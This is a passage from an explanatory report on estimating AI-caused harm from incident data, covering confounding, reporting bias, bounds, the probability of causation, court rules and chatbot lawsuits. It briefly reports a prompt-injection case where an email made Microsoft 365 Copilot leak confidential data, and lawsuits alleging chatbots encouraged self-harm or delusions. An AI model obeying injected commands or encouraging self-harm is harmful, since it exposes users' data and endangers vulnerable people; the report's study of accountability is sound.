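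*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) objects that researchers often don't justify their choice of benchmark and rarely account for the uncertainty in measuring it. Leaving out one covariate at a time can also mislead when several carry much of the same information. If a hospital records both pulse and blood pressure, dropping either may barely change the estimate, even though dropping both would change it a great deal. The analyst might then wrongly conclude that vital signs hardly matter.

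McClean and colleagues propose a model that uses measured confounding as a benchmark and assumes that hidden confounding is at most some multiple of it. The confidence interval can then include the uncertainty about the benchmark. They concede that someone could still pick benchmarks that make a result look robust.

Assuming that a hidden variable's ρ is no higher than those of the measured covariates can also understate the bias. In the pension study, no measured covariate had a correlation above 0.5, and applying that limit to the hidden variable raises the lower confidence limit from $2,497 to about $4,600. In the hospital example, severity has a correlation of exactly 1, so the same assumption would have wrongly halved the estimated bias.

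### Why these methods don't cover selective reporting

Ding and VanderWeele state that their method concerns only unmeasured confounding, not selection or measurement error. Before Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the vehicle data, for example, Waymo's relative risk was a misleading 1.8, which has an E-value of 3.0. An analyst might therefore have said that only a fairly strong hidden confounder could explain why Waymo's cars crashed more, when the real explanation was uneven reporting.

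In the hospital, the reports adjusted for severity give a relative risk of 3.0, with a large E-value of 5.4. The true relative risk is 1.2, and uneven reporting accounts for the entire gap. The formula in *Long Story Short* has the same limitation, because if the outcome is a reported miss, it bounds the error in the effect on reported misses rather than on all misses.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to deal with missing outcomes that starts with no assumptions at all. The risk in any group is an average over people whose outcomes we know and people whose outcomes we don't:

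risk = (risk among known × share known) + (risk among unknown × share unknown)

The data give everything needed to calculate the overall risk except the risk among people whose outcomes are unknown, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The range for the overall risk is therefore exactly as wide as the share of people in that group.

This is useful when 5% of outcomes are missing, but in incident reports nearly all of them are. Of the hospital's 70,000 severe visits with the tool, 168 led to a reported miss, and nobody knows for certain what happened in the other 99.76%. The risk of a miss in a severe visit could be anywhere from 0.24% to 100% with the tool and from 0.08% to 100% without it, so the true relative risk lies between 0.0024 and 1,250.

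The problem remains even with complete records, because we still don't know what would have happened to each patient under the alternative. If every missed diagnosis is recorded but we assume nothing about confounding, the tool's average effect lies between −49.5 and 50.5 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, such bounds are always 100 points wide and include zero.

Srivastava and Sah describe Manski's bounds as "directly applicable" to testing their automation framework with incident databases. An analyst can apply them, but they would place no limits on the relative risk if the database recorded neither visit totals nor harms that occurred without AI.

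Manski and Molinari (2020) had a similar problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test by 6 April 2020, so the worst-case range for the state's infection rate was more than 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed, as few would dispute, that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Together with a rough range for how often tests missed an infection, this assumption narrowed the possible infection rates to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

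That is still very wide, but wide bounds can settle some questions. In Italy, for example, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died, while the same approach showed that the death rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6%.

Many coronavirus tests came back negative, so assuming that untested people were infected at no higher a rate than tested people gave a meaningful upper limit. The equivalent assumption wouldn't help with incident reports. Every valid report describes a harm, so the upper limit on the rate of harm in unreported visits would be 100%, which is true of any rate.

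### Narrowing the range with outside knowledge

Information about reporting is more useful. The true relative risk equals the relative risk in the reports divided by the reporting ratio, so limits on that ratio give limits on the true relative risk. The table starts from the adjusted figure of 3.0 and does not account for sampling error.

| What the analyst is willing to assume about severe visits | True relative risk |
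|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0024 to 1,250 |
| At most 10% of visits end in a missed diagnosis | 0.024 to 125 |
| People report between 4% and 16% of misses in each group | 0.75 to 12 |
| People report misses with the tool one to four times as readily as others | 0.75 to 3 |
| People report misses with the tool two to three times as readily as others | 1 to 1.5 |

In the third row, the tool's reporting rate can be anywhere from a quarter of the other rate (4% against 16%) to four times as high. The fourth row leaves out the case where staff hide the tool's failures, which lowers the upper limit from 12 to 3 but keeps the lower limit at 0.75. At that row's limits, the tool might prevent a quarter of the misses its patients would otherwise suffer or cause two-thirds of the misses they do suffer. Neither row's range shows whether the tool harms or helps. Allowing for sampling error would widen the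 fourth row's range to roughly 0.5 to 4.3.

The tool causes harm if people report misses with it less than three times as readily as other misses, and prevents harm if they report them more than three times as readily. This threshold is more useful to a regulator than an E-value of 5.4 because it identifies what someone needs to measure, which is how readily people report each kind of miss.

A range that includes 1 may also be enough for a decision. A regulator who would withdraw the tool only if it at least quadrupled the risk could rule out withdrawal if the upper limit were 3, but not if it were 12.

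Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises researchers for "incredible certitude", meaning exact answers that depend on assumptions nobody can support. One variety is "dueling certitudes", in which different assumptions lead to contradictory predictions. For example, using the hospital's reports, the tool's developer could assume a reporting ratio of 4 and announce that the tool cuts missed diagnoses by 25%, while a critic could assume a ratio of 1 and announce that it triples them. Both calculations would be correct, and publishing the range of results would show that the two disagree only about reporting.

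### Confounding and reporting together

Real incident data have both problems, and checking them one at a time can make a result look sturdier than it is. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, showed that the limits multiply. Treating a report as an imperfect measurement of a harm, and leaving aside any further selection, their result becomes:

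relative risk in reports / true relative risk ≤ reporting ratio × a × b / (a + b − 1)

If false reports are more uneven than true ones, the analyst has to use the ratio for false reports instead.

Suppose the hospital has only reports and never recorded severity, so the relative risk appears to be 4.9. With a reporting ratio of 2.5 and the earlier confounding limit of 1.75, the true relative risk must be at least 4.9 / (2.5 × 1.75) = 1.12, and the tool would still correctly appear harmful. But if the reporting ratio could be as high as 4, the lower limit falls to 0.7 and the direction of the effect is uncertain again.

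Smith and colleagues also offer a joint E-value, the number *x* at which *x*³ / (2*x* − 1) equals the observed relative risk. For the adjusted figure of 3.0, *x* is about 2.1. A reporting ratio of 2.1 could therefore explain the whole result if a hidden confounder was also 2.1 times as common among the tool's patients and multiplied their risk by 2.1. Confounding alone would need a strength of 5.4 to explain the result, and uneven reporting alone would need a ratio of 3.

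They applied the same approach to a study in which children whose mothers took vitamins during pregnancy had about half the usual risk of leukaemia (0.51, confidence interval 0.30 to 0.89). Mothers of children with cancer may remember their pregnancies differently, and mothers who take vitamins may live more healthily in other ways. Adjusting for plausible values of these two biases moved the estimate to 0.89 (0.52 to 1.56), so they could explain the apparent protection.

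### Where could a plausible reporting ratio come from?

All of these ranges depend on the limits assumed for reporting, which can't be estimated from the reports themselves. Outside studies more often measure how much harm is reported than how reporting differs when AI is involved. For example, US hospitals' own surveillance was found to miss half of patient harms, but that finding doesn't give the reporting ratio for an AI tool.

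Borrowing a reporting ratio from another setting is risky too. National estimates of unreported property-damage crashes imply a ratio of at least 2.5 for Waymo, and dividing the raw relative risk of 1.8 by 2.5 gives about 0.7. Teoh and colleagues instead read the crash descriptions and cut Waymo's crashes from 372 to 64, equivalent to a ratio of 5.8, which gave a relative risk of 0.32. The national estimates probably leave out many of the trivial bumps that Waymo had to report, so treating 2.5 as the exact ratio would have greatly understated the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

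A hospital can get a narrower range by measuring its own ratio. The earlier audit of 10,000 charts from severe visits put the true relative risk between 0.93 and 1.55, without any assumption about how readily people report. Even the wider range of 0.75 to 3 depended on assuming that nobody was hiding the tool's mistakes.

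## Can a statistical effect show that a deployment caused one person's harm?

Even if everyone accepted that the triage tool multiplies the risk of a missed diagnosis by 1.2, a patient who sued the hospital would still have to show that the tool caused their own missed diagnosis. Lawyers call this specific causation, as distinct from general causation, which concerns whether the tool raises the risk at all. Epidemiologists mostly study general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for US judges.

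### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the chance that a person who suffered harm would have escaped it without the deployment:

probability of causation = P(Y(0) = 0 | D = 1, Y = 1)

Here D = 1 means that staff used the tool, Y = 1 that they missed the diagnosis, and Y(0) = 0 that they would have got it right without the tool. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity and work out what group data can reveal about it. If nothing confounds the comparison, it lies between two limits:

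lower limit = (RR − 1) / RR

upper limit = (1 − risk without the tool) / risk with the tool

RR is the relative risk, and the lower limit is called the excess fraction. For the hospital's severe patients, the lower limit is (1.2 − 1) / 1.2, or 17%. The second formula gives 98% / 2.4%, which is more than 100%, so the upper limit is 100%.

The range is this wide because the data show only a net effect. Among the 70,000 severe patients whom staff triaged with the tool, there were 1,680 missed diagnoses, 280 more than there would have been without it. Each row of this table is consistent with those totals:

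| Misses the tool caused | Misses the tool prevented | Net increase | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 0 | 280 | 17% |
| 400 | 120 | 280 | 24% |
| 840 | 560 | 280 | 50% |
| 1,680 | 1,400 | 280 | 100% |

In the last row, the tool prevented all 1,400 misses that would have happened without it, and caused 1,680 misses in other patients. That is far-fetched, since some illnesses are hard to spot by any method. But even a perfect randomised trial couldn't rule it out, because it too shows each patient's outcome only with the tool or only without it.

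The probability is exactly 17% only if the tool never prevents a miss, the earlier assumption called monotone treatment response. Hospitals buy triage tools partly to catch patients whom nurses overlook, so the true figure is probably higher, but the data can't show by how much.

The upper limit falls below 100% only when harm is common. For example, if the tool had raised the risk of a miss from 60% to 80%, the probability of causation would lie between 25% and 50%.

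Knowing more about the patient can raise the lower limit. Suppose 7,000 of the 70,000 severe patients were on dialysis, and the tool raised their risk from 2% to 12% while lowering everyone else's from 2% to 1.33%. The totals would still be 1,680 misses with the tool and 1,400 without it. A dialysis patient with a missed diagnosis could show a probability of causation of at least 83%, but the lower limit for the other patients would be zero.

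Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give a more extreme example. A treatment cuts the overall risk of harm from 45% to 25%, yet causes at least 60% of the harms among people who receive it, because it protects half the population and endangers the other half. They also developed a way to estimate these limits from randomised experiments, using flexible algorithms and the same cross-fitting as double machine learning. Causal machine learning can therefore help with individual cases by estimating the limits more precisely, but it does not remove the gap between them.

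Confounding distorts the excess fraction as well, which is why the hospital's crude relative risk of 1.96 gave 49%. Tian and Pearl derive a correction:

lower limit = excess fraction + (risk among people without the tool − risk if nobody used it) / share of all visits that had both the tool and a miss

For the hospital, this is 0.49 + (0.95% − 1.25%) / 0.93%, which brings the lower limit back to 17%. The 1.25% has to come from a trial or from adjusting for severity.

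Occasionally, a trial and ordinary records together settle whether an exposure caused one person's harm. In an invented lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, a trial finds that 16 in 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the excess fraction is 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of the others. Among 1,000 patients, that means 1 death among the 500 who took the drug and 14 among the 500 who didn't. The trial implies 14 deaths per 1,000 if nobody takes the drug, and the non-users account for all of them. Everyone who chose the drug and died would therefore have survived without it, so the probability of causation is 100%. The example is contrived and ignores sampling error, but it shows that a low relative risk in a trial doesn't always defeat an individual claim.

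### The rule that a relative risk must exceed two

In a US civil case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The excess fraction exceeds 50% exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2, and some courts have used a relative risk above 2 as a test.

Early examples come from lawsuits over the swine flu vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman lists many of the rulings on the blog Tortini (2011). In *Cook v. United States* (1982), the court reasoned that a relative risk above two meant a "greater than 50% chance" that vaccination had caused a given case. In 2004 a federal court in California required women who blamed breast implants for their illness to show a "doubling of the risk", according to Zhang, Wang and Miao. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces* explains that some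 national insurance schemes apply the same idea to cancers that may be work-related.

Courts don't apply the rule uniformly. In 1999, an appeals court rejected a version of it in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* includes a 2005 appeal in which the judges discussed the threshold but didn't decide whether to require it.

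Claims over the French diabetes drug benfluorex are an example above the threshold. A study of over a million diabetic patients found that those who took the drug were 3.1 times as likely to need hospital treatment for heart valve disease (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.0). If the comparison was free of confounding, the probability of causation for a patient treated in hospital was at least 68%, or 58% at the lower end of the interval. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) describes the study's adjustments as relatively crude, so it is doubtful that the comparison met this condition. By September 2014 the manufacturer had agreed to compensate more than 350 people.

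The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland objected in 1989 that a relative risk below 2 does not mean the probability of causation is below 50%. The excess fraction is only a lower limit on that probability. It can be too low because the exposure also prevents some cases, as in the hospital table, or because the exposure makes harm happen earlier than it otherwise would have.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the timing problem with two pairs of twins. One twin in each pair is exposed to something dangerous. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies, and the unexposed twin dies some years later, before the study ends. Both twins in the second pair survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died by the end of the study, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero. Yet the exposure caused the only death in the exposed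 group by making it happen sooner. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* says that courts count hastening a harm as causing it, and it describes confusing the excess fraction with the probability of causation as a common fallacy.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent accepts the statistical objection in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* but sees a use for the threshold. Tortini's *Broadbent on the Relative Risk > 2 Argument* quotes him as saying that a relative risk above 2 can prove causation if there is no other evidence, but that "RR < 2 does not disprove causation". *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking, takes much the same view. It adds that the claimant must be typical of the people in the studies and that courts must weigh the relative risk with all the other evidence.

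Schachtman replies on Tortini that Greenland's objections are potentially true but speculative, and that the burden of proof remains on the claimant. If there is serious evidence that an exposure affects some people much more than others, researchers can study the affected group and use its relative risk instead. Another post, *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's explanation that a regulator may restrict a substance even when the probability that it causes harm is very low, while a court requires a probability above 50%.

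The reply about the burden of proof is a reasonable argument about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't show that causation is unlikely. The point about subgroups is stronger, because a dialysis patient in the example above would have a relative risk of 6 and a good case, even though the relative risk for all severe patients is 1.2. But the patient would need the hospital's data to discover this, and a rule that puts the whole burden on claimants is harsher when the defendant holds the evidence.

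The threshold also makes liability jump. If statistics were the only evidence, a company could avoid paying any of the claimants at a relative risk of 1.9, although it caused at least 47% of their harms. At 2.1, it could have to compensate all of them, including up to 48% who would have suffered the harm anyway.

The rule is also reliable only if the relative risk is accurate. A court that relied on the figure of 3.0 from the hospital's uneven reports might find for every patient, even though the true lower limit is 17%.

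### Investigating the case itself

Claimants can also look for evidence about what happened to them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. Some lie in the system, such as its training or the developer's standing instructions, and others in its circumstances, such as a misleading web page. The third group consists of errors in carrying out the task, such as overlooking an important input. To tell them apart, investigators need three kinds of information, which the table applies to a triage tool:

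| Information | What it includes | What it might show about a missed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs, outputs, written reasoning, times | Whether the tool received the patient's correct blood pressure, and how it ranked the patient |
| System details and access | Exact version, record of changes, settings | Whether a recent update had changed the ranking |
| Information on connected tools | Which other software the system used, and any errors | Whether the patient-record software failed to return old test results |

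Public information is rarely enough to establish the cause of a particular incident. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak confidential data. According to the paper, outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the commands hidden in the email from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway. Copilot's written reasoning would help, although a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

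The logs may also no longer exist. When the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers had agreements under which developers stored nothing. A missed diagnosis can easily go unnoticed for more than 30 days. The paper recommends keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions.

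Investigators can rule out causation from a log more easily than they can establish it. If the log shows that the tool ranked a patient as urgent and staff examined the patient at once, the ranking didn't cause a delay. But if the tool ranked the patient as low priority, investigators still have to work out whether staff would have examined the patient sooner without that ranking.

### What re-running a system can show

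Investigators can sometimes answer part of that question by running the system again with one thing changed. If a nurse typed in the wrong blood pressure, investigators can enter the correct figure and see whether the ranking changes. If they have the same version, settings and every other input, and the system always gives the same output for the same input, the rerun shows exactly what the system would have done with the correct figure.

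Chatbot replies are usually somewhat random, so investigators would have to repeat the run many times. Suppose they feed a logged conversation into the original version 1,000 times and get 900 harmful replies, then add a safeguard and get 50 in another 1,000 runs. By the same logic as the excess fraction, the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the original harmful reply is at least (0.9 − 0.05) / 0.9, or about 94%.

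This works for only one reply at a time. If the chatbot had answered differently, the user's next message would probably have been different too, and no log contains that message. In a conversation that lasted months, the real log stops being useful for inferring how the alternative conversation would have gone soon after the first changed reply.

Re-running a system can't show what a person would have done. A prediction affects a patient only through a clinician's decisions, so Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues needed assumptions about outcomes to reuse old trials for new models. They concede that even their assumption that correct predictions do no harm could fail, for example if physicians act against them.

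A hospital could collect better evidence by asking nurses to record their own ranking before they see the tool's. If a nurse had written "urgent" and then followed the tool's "low priority", the investigator would have good evidence of what that nurse would have done alone. But a doctor who examined the patient earlier might still have missed the illness. To judge how likely that was, the investigator would need group statistics on similar patients whom doctors did examine early. The log makes those statistics more relevant by helping the investigator identify similar patients.

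### What courts have decided about chatbots

Families who sue over chatbots and self-harm face this problem with much less data than a hospital has. The earlier estimates of failing conversations count bad replies, not injuries, so they give no relative risk to compare with the threshold of 2. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a page on a health app's website that draws on court dockets and official websites, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026.

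The case that went furthest was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims and that the app wasn't a product under product liability law. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, but she did not rule on whether the app had caused the death.

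The question never went to trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, and on 15 October the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case. The settlement terms are not on the docket. Moen reports that three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements and permanent dismissals that month.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In November a court approved the procedure for selling the business, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A sale could change who holds the conversation logs that an investigator would need.

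Companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, including to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, so a settlement is weak evidence about causation. Coding settled lawsuits as confirmed harms in an incident database would be a mistake.

Families and individuals are still bringing new claims, mostly against OpenAI. These claims are unproven and raise different causal questions. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the logs contain such a schedule and medical evidence shows that she followed it, much of the causal chain would be documented. The court would still have to consider whether she would have reduced her medication anyway.

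The causal chain is harder to trace in a July lawsuit by a California man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that ChatGPT, lacking safeguards, deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Bipolar disorder raises the risk of suicide even without a chatbot, which would help the defence. But it might also make a person more susceptible to a chatbot that agrees with delusions. If so, the average effect across all users would understate the effect on him.

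A company can also win without disputing causation. A woman who sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept that argument even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT.

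Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June 2026, and at least six other states followed on 14 October. Moen found no rulings in these cases. The lawsuits may depend less on what caused one person's death, because they concern how the company treated consumers in general.

### Which deployment caused the harm?

Richards and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database (AIID) defines a developer as whoever produced all or part of the system, and a deployer as whoever is responsible for it in the real world. These roles can be hard to assign. In a case that reached a California federal court in November 2026, a North Carolina couple allege that their 13-year-old daughter used Google's Gemini chatbot on a school-issued laptop, and that it drew her into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). Google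 developed Gemini, but an AIID editor could name Google, the school or both as the deployer.

More than one party can be a full cause of the same harm. Suppose the triage tool's 280 additional misses among severe patients happen only because the hospital requires nurses to follow the tool's ranking. Withdrawing the tool would prevent all 280, and so would dropping the requirement. The developer and the hospital would each account for 280 misses, although only 280 occurred. For any patient harmed by the combination, their probabilities of causation would add up to more than 100%, so a court would need some other principle to divide the damages.

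If the tool ranked a patient as low priority on a night when a staff shortage would have caused the same delay, removing either one alone would not have prevented the harm. A but-for test, like the one AIID editors apply, would then identify neither as the cause.

To separate the tool's effect from the effect of requiring nurses to follow it, an analyst would need data on hospitals that used the tool but let nurses overrule it. Users' behavior could also change the tool's effect, for example if patients at one hospital exaggerate their symptoms to get a higher ranking.

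The right comparison also depends on what the law holds each party responsible for. When governments sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, some defendants argued that smoking saves health services money because smokers die younger. Dawid and colleagues report that courts usually refused to hear this defence and instead compared the real costs with those of a world in which people lived just as long but were healthier. The choice of comparison was a policy decision that courts could not have derived from data.

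The *Garcia* ruling points to a similarly specific comparison for chatbots. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. For the defect claims, the relevant alternative is the same app with the missing features added. A study comparing people who used Character.AI with people who used no chatbot would not isolate the effect of those features.
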